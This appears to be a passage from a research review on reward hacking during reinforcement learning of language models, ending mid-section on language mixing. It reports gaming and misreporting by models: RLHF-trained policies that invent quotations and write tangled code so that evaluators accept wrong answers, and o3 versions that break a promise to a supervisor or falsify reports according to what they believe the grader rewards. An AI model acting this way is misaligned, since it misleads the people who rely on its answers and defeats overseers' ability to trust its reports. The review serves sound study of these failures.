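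Reward models that write out their verdicts have the same weakness. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the judges used to train its reasoning model preferred longer outputs regardless of reasoning quality. Correcting the judges before training often failed to prevent the problem during training. The developers therefore tracked length alongside task success throughout the run and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a variant called "stalling tokens", in which reasoning models pad their reasoning.

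### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human approval and correctness separately on two tasks where the truth is known. The summary and length experiments did not check whether answers were correct.

The first task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. It was trained against either a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, or a task-specific one, trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages.

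The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers used a rule that imitated human checking. In a pilot study, people had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs. The policy therefore earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest of a problem's tests (34 on average), and 0 otherwise. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between the full set of tests and human verdicts.

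The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the passage answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own inputs. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

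| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues computed the last column only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair. In programming, approval and the error rate each rose by about 14 points. If correctness barely changed, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

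Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every setting, which is too many for a few gullible people to account for the increase. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

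On the passage questions, the untrained model often argued badly for wrong answers. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, its arguments were consistent, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to spot. It also selected misleading extracts from the passage and invented more convincing evidence. Asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, it wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds and supported this with made-up quotations, one of which put the benefit to the British economy at $1.7 billion a year. An evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct, although even a genuine figure for the economy would not show that publishers had more funds.

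After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of following the logic. Each evaluator wrote three to five tests, and the wrong programs could often pass them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

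This loss of readability arose under a rule-based reward. Unlike the garbled summaries, the tangled code made people more likely to approve of the result.

### Whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and dispute this description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the policy had little to learn in the passage experiments besides how to mislead.

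The code cut each passage to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage, so they couldn't reward an answer for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy settled on giving the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

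A revised setup for the general reward model used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering. A new prompt also warned the reward model against quotations that don't appear in the passage. Accuracy rose from about 49% to just over 70%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. With the new model and prompts but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

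In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They add that many training setups shorten their inputs and that they never explicitly rewarded deception. Imitating such people is a fair reason to limit the reward models' input, but not to hide most of the passage from the policy, which would have the document in ordinary use.

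The critique shows that the passage results are poor evidence about well-run training with newer models. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their critique doesn't refute the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. The policy in their corrected run was wrong less often, but its remaining errors could still have become more persuasive.

The programming result is less affected. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment with these problems fixed. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the original paper's title: training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people when convincing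 wrong answers can earn as much reward as right ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the style of answers. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The study counted these features but didn't test whether people believed the answers.

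### Shortcuts that fool the reward model and shortcuts that fool people

The unreadable summaries and the persuasive but wrong programs both earned a high reward without being good. People rejected the summaries because the policy had exploited the reward model's errors in predicting raters' judgments, but they approved the programs because the policy had exploited the raters' own errors.

Human evaluation is subject to raters' errors but not to the reward model's. If training increases the reward model's own error, the reward score rises but human approval doesn't, so comparing the two reveals the problem. Stiennon and colleagues detected the decline in their summaries this way, though anyone reading a few samples would also have seen it.

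If training increases the raters' error instead, the score and approval rise together, as they would if the answers had improved. The evaluators' approval can't reveal the error because they make the same mistake that was learned or copied from people into the reward. Wen and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had the correct answers to the questions and a full set of tests for the programs. Without them, the 14-point rise in approval of the programs would have looked like progress. A falling programming score likewise revealed the problem at DeepSeek, as the next section describes.

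Using more raters reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. In the summary project, taking the majority choice of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But if most people find an invented statistic convincing, a larger panel will approve it more consistently. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that spot checks by developers have the same limitation, since developers can be misled too. They also tested an automated check, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar method had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but their probe did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained.

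Length can belong to either category. Contractors preferred longer summaries when the limit was 48 tokens, and some of the extra length probably made the summaries more informative. In the audits described earlier, however, people usually chose the shorter of two matched answers, while reward models tended to score the longer one higher. A policy that keeps adding words may therefore get better ratings from people at first, whether or not its answers deserve them, but later improve only its reward model score.

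Whether a shortcut fools people also depends on how much time and training they have. In an earlier OpenAI project, contractors gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered mediocre, and the model learned to write more of them. For the summary study, Stiennon and colleagues trained their contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the contractors' choices matched the researchers' own. They also asked contractors to write down what they understood from a summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once the reader has seen the post. On one set of comparisons, contractors then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Such training helps raters catch only the flaws that the researchers can see.

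## Single training runs followed over time

Most of the studies so far compare a policy before and after training, or plot its quality against KL distance. Researchers who follow one run step by step can also see how a behavior that is rare at first comes to dominate the policy's answers.

### How a rare habit spreads

Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to any answer that opens with an apology, and the policy opens 1% of its answers that way. Training can reinforce these openings only when one appears in the policy's samples.

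Under GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, reports groups of 16. If 1% of answers contain an apology, only about 15% of groups that size include one, and the other groups have no direct effect on how often the model apologizes.

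Suppose a group contains one apology, which scores 2, and the plain answers each score 1. The mean is then 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the apology's advantage is 3.87 and each plain answer's is −0.26. The table shows the same calculation for groups with more apologies.

| Apologies among 16 answers | Advantage of each apology | Advantage of each plain answer | Sum of the apologies' advantages |
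|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

As apologies become more common, each one earns a smaller advantage, but their combined effect grows until half the answers contain one. In a simplified policy that learns only how often to apologise, each step raises the log-odds of an apology, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to the last column averaged over many groups. If each step adds a hundredth of that average, apologies take about 170 steps to go from 1% to 10% of answers, but only 36 more to reach 50% and another 36 to reach 90%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such growth "rich-get-richer". A developer who reads a few samples early in the run could easily miss the habit.

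The size of the bonus makes no difference in this example. If an apology earned only 0.01 extra, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the bonus, leaving every advantage unchanged. In practice, answers also differ in other ways that affect their scores. If those differences had a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.01 would make the advantages of apologies only about 0.01 higher on average than those of other answers. But the other differences can shrink during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that late in training, when the answers in a group have become more alike, reward models often give them all nearly identical scores. A flaw in the reward model that was too small to matter at the start could then become important.

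A KL penalty would limit this growth, but DeepSeek's was weak. In the first stage of R1's training, the penalty weight β was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept the policy near a recent version of itself, which could already have learned the behavior.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that developers can partly forecast how behaviours will spread during reinforcement learning. The model's developers used ideas from population genetics to make predictions from two measurements: how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how many standard deviations its rewards were above those of the alternatives within a group. They used the predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unnecessary markdown and answers built from templates.

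### Habits that spread without earning anything

A habit can also spread because it accompanies good answers. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, the other 12 score 0, and the reward ignores formatting. Three of the correct answers and three of the wrong ones use headings. The advantages of these six answers add up to 3.46, so training makes headings more likely. If correct answers also use headings more often than wrong ones on other prompts, the effect accumulates instead of averaging out.

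Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this "trait hitchhiking" and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait's average changes according to its covariance with success. The rule given earlier for how mean quality changes under optimisation has the same form. The paper's estimates closely tracked the changes measured in models trained with GRPO. The spread of a habit therefore doesn't prove that the reward favours it, and removing a reward model's preference for headings might not stop headings from spreading.

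Chance also affects which habits a run reinforces, especially rare ones. DeepSeek's policy wrote 512 answers per step, so a habit found in one answer in a million would appear about once every 2,000 steps, and a shorter run might never reinforce it. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, using the model's own ratings of its answers as the reward. Half the runs used one rating prompt and half used another, but all 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some professed love for the universe, others wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

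Zhong describes this as a toy project, and ratings without any criteria probably make the outcome depend more on chance than an ordinary reward model does. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the cases below, because a single run at most shows that a shortcut can take over, not how often it would.

### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model

DeepSeek trained R1 with two stages of reinforcement learning. Both stages used rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic, and a further reward discouraged language mixing, which had appeared in an earlier model. The second stage added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests.

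DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on preferences judged by another language model, its chatbot DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order to offset any preference for the first or second position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. This left 66,000 pairs, all on questions that didn't call for reasoning. To discourage a bias towards length, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the whole dataset.

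During training against this reward model, the policy's reward rose while its performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as reward hacking and warns that training for more steps with preference-based rewards may cause it. The team therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

The curve shows that a policy's preference score can rise while its ability falls, but reward hacking is only one possible cause. The reward model was trained on questions unrelated to programming contests, and a policy can lose skill at one task because training adapts it to others. The evidence for reward hacking would be stronger if the policy's answers to general requests had become worse while their scores rose. DeepSeek doesn't report testing for this or identify a shortcut that the policy learned.

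DeepSeek-V3 chose the preferred answers, which limits what the case can show about human raters. If the policy was exploiting the reward model, it might have exploited V3's own biases or the reward model's mistakes in predicting V3's choices. Length could still have been the shortcut, even though the lengths were balanced on average. Preferred answers could have been longer on some kinds of question and shorter on others, and a reward model could learn both patterns.

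R1's training made limited use of preference-based rewards, and people still liked its answers. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place on Chatbot Arena in a ranking adjusted for style, including length and formatting. But without a version trained for longer on the same rewards to compare it with, the ranking can't show whether stopping at 400 steps helped.

### The apology case and a run rewarded for legal style

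Huang and colleagues describe a real case like the apology example above, in which a reward model had learned during its own training to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this preference until the reinforcement learning run collapsed. They attribute such failures partly to keeping the reward model fixed while the policy's answers change.

They give no figures for this case, so we can't tell how quickly the apologies spread or how much the scores rose. They also don't explain why the reward model favoured apologies. Raters may have liked the apologies themselves, or something else that appeared with them.

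In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward formula they wrote themselves, with no preference data or learned reward model. The formula counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and ignored whether the answer was correct. It measured each count in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three in either direction.

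Early in training, the average reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45. Accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training changed as follows:

| Training step | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50.0% | 42 |
| 30 | 44.0% | 37 |
| 45 | 33.3% | 28 |

The first drop is only five questions, which could easily be chance. The final result is much clearer, with accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions falling from 50.0% (no better than guessing) before training to 7.2% after all 476 steps.

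The main reason was that the model rarely gave an answer after training. The prompt asked it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among responses with an answer, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but only about 35 responses had one after training. On the smaller set, accuracy among answered questions fell, with one correct out of five.

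Sahoo and Shenk call the behaviour "strategic abstention" and point out that leaving out the answer carries no penalty under their formula. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that many responses may have been cut off before the final line. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and averaged 250 in the second half of training, yet the formula kept rewarding extra words up to a length of about 308 words, more than would fit. Under either explanation, the reward had pushed the model towards responses that were useless to the person asking. A test with a higher limit would help to separate the two.

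The run also illustrates how a shortcut's growth depends on how often it appears in the model's samples. Length had the smallest weight in the formula, yet it changed the most relative to its initial spread, from an average of 107 words to 193. Almost any group of answers includes some longer than others, so training could reinforce length from the start. The untrained model produced only about one citation per 18 answers, so training had far fewer chances to reinforce citations. This probably explains part of the difference, though the limits on each count and the ease of adding words may also have mattered.

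### Learning one shortcut or learning what the grader wants

A policy can learn to apologise without representing anything about the reward model. If developers replaced the reward model with one that penalised apologies, the habit would persist until further training removed it. A policy that had learned to work out what its grader rewards could change its behaviour as soon as it learned of the replacement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this more general tendency "reward-seeking" and bases its test on the same distinction.

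Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If both copies tend to write code in the grader's preferred style, the model is giving the grader's preference more weight than the users'. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't work as well, because a model might assume that users want the same thing.

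Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. But the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main tests.

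Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
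| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. A simple habit of breaking promises would not explain why the model's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

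Learning to exploit particular flaws may encourage exploitation more generally, but the evidence varies by model. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with versions that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that the GPT-OSS models carried cheating over from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

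The o3 result may not hold for other training runs either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is evidence against assuming that such training always produces reward-seeking.

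The variety of training tasks could partly explain the difference. Suppose a run divides 1,000 steps equally among several tasks, each with its own exploitable flaw. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one task for 500 steps if there are two tasks, but for only 10 steps if there are 100. Working out what each grader checks can earn reward on every task, so training can reinforce that strategy for all 1,000 steps, regardless of the number of tasks.

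*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to win out over behaviours that earn reward without any reasoning about reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups, but even if it correctly accounts for how traits grow, that doesn't by itself establish that reward-seeking will be one of the traits that grow.

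### How much of this applies to RLHF

A habit should spread in much the same way in RLHF, because the training algorithm uses only the rewards, whatever produced them. PPO usually compares an answer's reward with an estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average, but it also reinforces answers that do better than expected. The difference is in which habits earn extra reward. Sahoo and Shenk built a preference for legal style into their formula, so their run can't show how often reward models learn such preferences from human choices.

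The o3 findings are harder to generalize because Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding situations they tested. They suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversations, but they didn't test one.

Ordinary RLHF may produce less reward-seeking than training on coding problems. A coding run may use different tests for every problem, so a trick that passes one set often fails on the next. In RLHF, a single reward model usually scores the answers to all general requests. If it favours long or apologetic answers everywhere, the policy can earn extra reward just by writing them and has less to gain from reasoning about the grader. This difference would shrink if developers scored each answer against criteria written for that request, since the policy would gain more from working out the likely criteria.

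## Language mixing and poor readability in DeepSeek-R1 and later reasoning models

DeepSeek first reported language mixing in R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that never trained against a learned reward model. Accounts of RLHF failures nonetheless sometimes include language mixing and give DeepSeek's models as the example.

### R1-Zero's rewards and symptoms

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without the usual first step of teaching it to imitate good answers. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to write its reasoning, or chain of thought, between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning inside its tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team left out neural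 reward models because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

The training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. After the reasoning, it gave only the final answer, with no explanation a user could follow.

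Language mixing therefore doesn't require a reward trained on preferences. Whether such rewards can add to the problem is unclear from this one case, and finding out would require comparing models.

DeepSeek suggests that the mixing may come from the base model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, says that V3-Base learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and that this "might be the cause" of the mixing when no reward discourages it. It also says that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero could have picked up some effects of preference training from those answers, but most published chatbot answers use only one language, so they are unlikely to have caused the mixing.

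### How language can drift when the reward doesn't depend on it

A bilingual base model can mix languages, but that doesn't explain why mixing would become more common during training. Under GRPO, a reward for correct answers reinforces mixing whenever the mixed-language answers to a question are correct more often than the single-language ones, just as it reinforced headings in the earlier example.

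With this kind of reward, language mixing can spread because it helps the model reach correct answers, because it accompanies something else that helps, or by chance. The reward doesn't penalize it. A KL penalty would normally keep the policy close to the base model, but DeepSeek's was weak, and its reference policy was repeatedly updated during training.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers that mix languages score higher. They gave English mathematics problems to successive versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its answers) and then trained further with GRPO.

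| Training step | Answers that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforced mixing because mixed answers scored higher. That fits the first 800 steps, but at step 1,200 the mixed answers scored slightly lower, yet the model eventually mixed languages in every answer. The percentages are consistent with only 64 answers per version, in which case the score for single-language answers at step 1,200 is based on nine answers. The model may also be unusual, since two larger models distilled from R1 never mixed languages on English problems in the same study.

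*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately produced a shift in language. The researchers first trained a model on about 2,000 easy science questions to reason sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese, with a different pattern of behaviour in each language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward certain behaviour on one set of questions. The reward never depended on language, yet the model shifted towards Chinese, even on a second set of questions not used in the reinforcement learning. A language can therefore become more common because it accompanies behaviour that the reward favours.

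Drift can also replace the user's language altogether. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which designs rewards for reasoning in Greek, cites evidence that GRPO tends to return reasoning to the model's dominant language. In one cited case, a small model rewarded only for accuracy stopped reasoning in the intended language entirely. Adding a reward for consistent language fixed this without lowering accuracy.

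### Readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek made two main changes when it built R1. The first was to train the base model on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning. To make these examples, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer varied problems several times each, then kept answers that were correct and had a readable format, using filters for repetition and mixed languages. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model imitated their versions to produce more. DeepSeek-V3 translated any mixed reasoning into the language of the question and helped write a clear solution to go with it. People then checked the results.

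These examples made the reasoning legible and also changed how the model refers to itself. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging, but acknowledges that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

The second change was a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

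language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose all 16 answers to a Chinese question are correct, and 12 are entirely in Chinese while 4 contain 10% English words. Without the language reward, every answer scores 1 and the group provides no training signal. With it, the Chinese answers score 2.0 and the mixed ones 1.9. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.043, so each mixed answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and each Chinese one 0.58. A small difference in language therefore produces a strong training signal when the answers otherwise score the same. When some answers are wrong, correctness still matters more, because a correct answer with 10% English words scores 1.9 and a wrong one entirely in Chinese scores 1.0.

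To test this reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without it for about 5,000 steps. Language consistency gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. The published plot covers consistency values from 0.86 to 1.00, so most words apparently stayed in the target language even in the worse run. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, but the model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when trained with the reward.

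This is good evidence that a reward for consistent language prevents the decline, at least in a model that has already seen readable examples. The evidence that the reward reduces ability is weaker, because it comes from one pair of runs on a model much smaller than R1, and only one of the two benchmarks showed a loss.

DeepSeek accepted the loss because the reward "aligns with human preferences" and makes the output more readable. Human preferences therefore helped fix the problem, through people's rewriting and checking and through the developers' choice of what to reward. The reward itself was a simple count of words and did not use a model trained on people's choices.

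### The second stage of R1's training

DeepSeek also reports frequent language mixing in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. That stage combined rule-based rewards, learned rewards and the language reward. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the mixing appeared before or after the learned rewards were added, so the effects of the different rewards can't be separated.

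The helpfulness reward model is an unlikely cause of the language mixing, however, because it scored only the final summary. DeepSeek limited the scoring in this way to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The reward model therefore could not reward or penalise a change of language in the chain of thought, although training on the summaries could still have affected the reasoning indirectly. The safety reward model did score the whole response, including the chain of thought.

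Language mixing also persisted through the first stage, which used no learned rewards. When DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from the model at the end of that stage, it found some of the output chaotic and filtered out mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code.

### Comparing models with different training

If preference-trained rewards caused language mixing, models that had been through RLHF should mix languages more than their base models. Li and colleagues compared models from two families on 500 math problems, each written in both Chinese and English. They removed mathematical notation before counting, so that an "x" or "sin" in a Chinese sentence wouldn't count as English. The table shows their results for the Chinese versions.

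| Model | Main training after text prediction | Answers that mix | Switches per answer | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | imitation and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
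| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | mixed, with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The two models trained with RLHF mixed languages least, the opposite of what the common explanation predicts. Li and colleagues suggest that imitation training uses answers written in one language for people to read, and that RLHF then gives such answers higher rewards. The comparison can't show how much each step contributed. The reasoning models also differ from the others in several ways, including further imitation training, and Li and colleagues call their conclusion about the training stage preliminary.

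Mixing also depended heavily on the language of the prompt. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts but only 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Its reasoning tended to drift towards English, which Li and colleagues take to be its preferred language for reasoning. Even in its mixed answers, only about 4% of the text was in a language other than Chinese.

R1-Zero's results seem to contradict DeepSeek's account, because a smaller share of its answers contained a language switch than R1's. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always chose the most probable next token, which would have missed less likely switches. The comparison also depends on the measure. R1-Zero's mixed answers contained about two switches each, compared with about 16 for R1's, but a larger share of R1-Zero's text overall was in the other language. R1 does better on the share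 of words in the target language, which is what DeepSeek's language reward measures.

### Whether mixing languages helps

Li and colleagues argue that language mixing is a useful strategy rather than an accident of training. Some switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning have an obvious advantage. In one answer about polar coordinates, the Chinese text uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The English word is less ambiguous than its two Chinese equivalents and takes one token instead of two. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language entirely after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

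To test whether switching languages affected accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while the model answered the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, or 28 fewer correct answers out of 500. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. They suggest that the model was stronger in Chinese on those questions but still tended to switch to English.

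Blocking words is a crude test, as the researchers acknowledge. A model about to write "undefined" has to continue with a word to which it gave a lower probability, and this could disrupt its reasoning even if English had no advantage. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model learned to keep to one language during training, which gave it a chance to adapt, and its mathematics didn't suffer. Some of the 5.6-point loss may therefore come from imposing the restriction suddenly.

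Li and colleagues also tested individual switches by generating the rest of an answer with and without each one. Of 2,670 switches on the entrance-examination questions, some of them inserted by the researchers, 76% made no difference to whether the final answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% hurt. The researchers then trained a small network to predict a switch's effect and used it to block or insert switches as the model wrote. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 on the examination questions. The gains suggest that some switches help, but that the model's own switching was far from ideal.

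*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a broader study, found that the quality of the switching matters. It covered 14,000 chains of thought from 17 models, written in response to prompts in 23 languages. The models reasoned mainly in English for most non-English prompts, but often mainly in Chinese for prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. People usually mix languages that are used in the same places, so this pattern probably reflects which languages the models know best. Models often quoted part of the question, then switched to a stronger language to discuss it.

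A statistical comparison used about half of this collection, called CORE, and adjusted for differences between models, languages and questions. Correct answers were more common when the words used after a switch had the right meaning. Correctness had no significant relationship with how naturally the languages blended or how often the model switched, but irregular bursts of switching were associated with worse results.

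Lin and Jurgens then fine-tuned three models in various ways and analysed about 80,000 further answers in seven languages. Accurate wording was again associated with correct answers. The odds of a correct answer were nearly twice as high when a model reasoned mainly in English as when it reasoned mainly in the language of the prompt. But frequent switching was now associated with wrong answers, and bursts of switching, previously associated with wrong answers, were now slightly associated with correct ones. The findings about the pattern of switching are therefore less dependable than those about accurate wording.

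Drift and usefulness can both explain language mixing. A model that is weak in Swahili may reason better in English, and a reward for correct answers will then reinforce switching to English. The same reward won't penalize the many switches that don't affect the answer, even if they annoy readers. An English chain of thought may be of no use to a Swahili speaker even when it produces the right answer.

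### When a judge model contributes to mixing

Learned rewards can still encourage mixing if the reward for consistent language has a loophole. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a method for training models to reason in the language of the question. Software identifies the languages in each response, and the response gets a penalty of 1 unless the software detects only the question's language. M-Thinker also rewards reasoning that matches a reliable English chain of thought for the same problem, as judged by a stronger language model.

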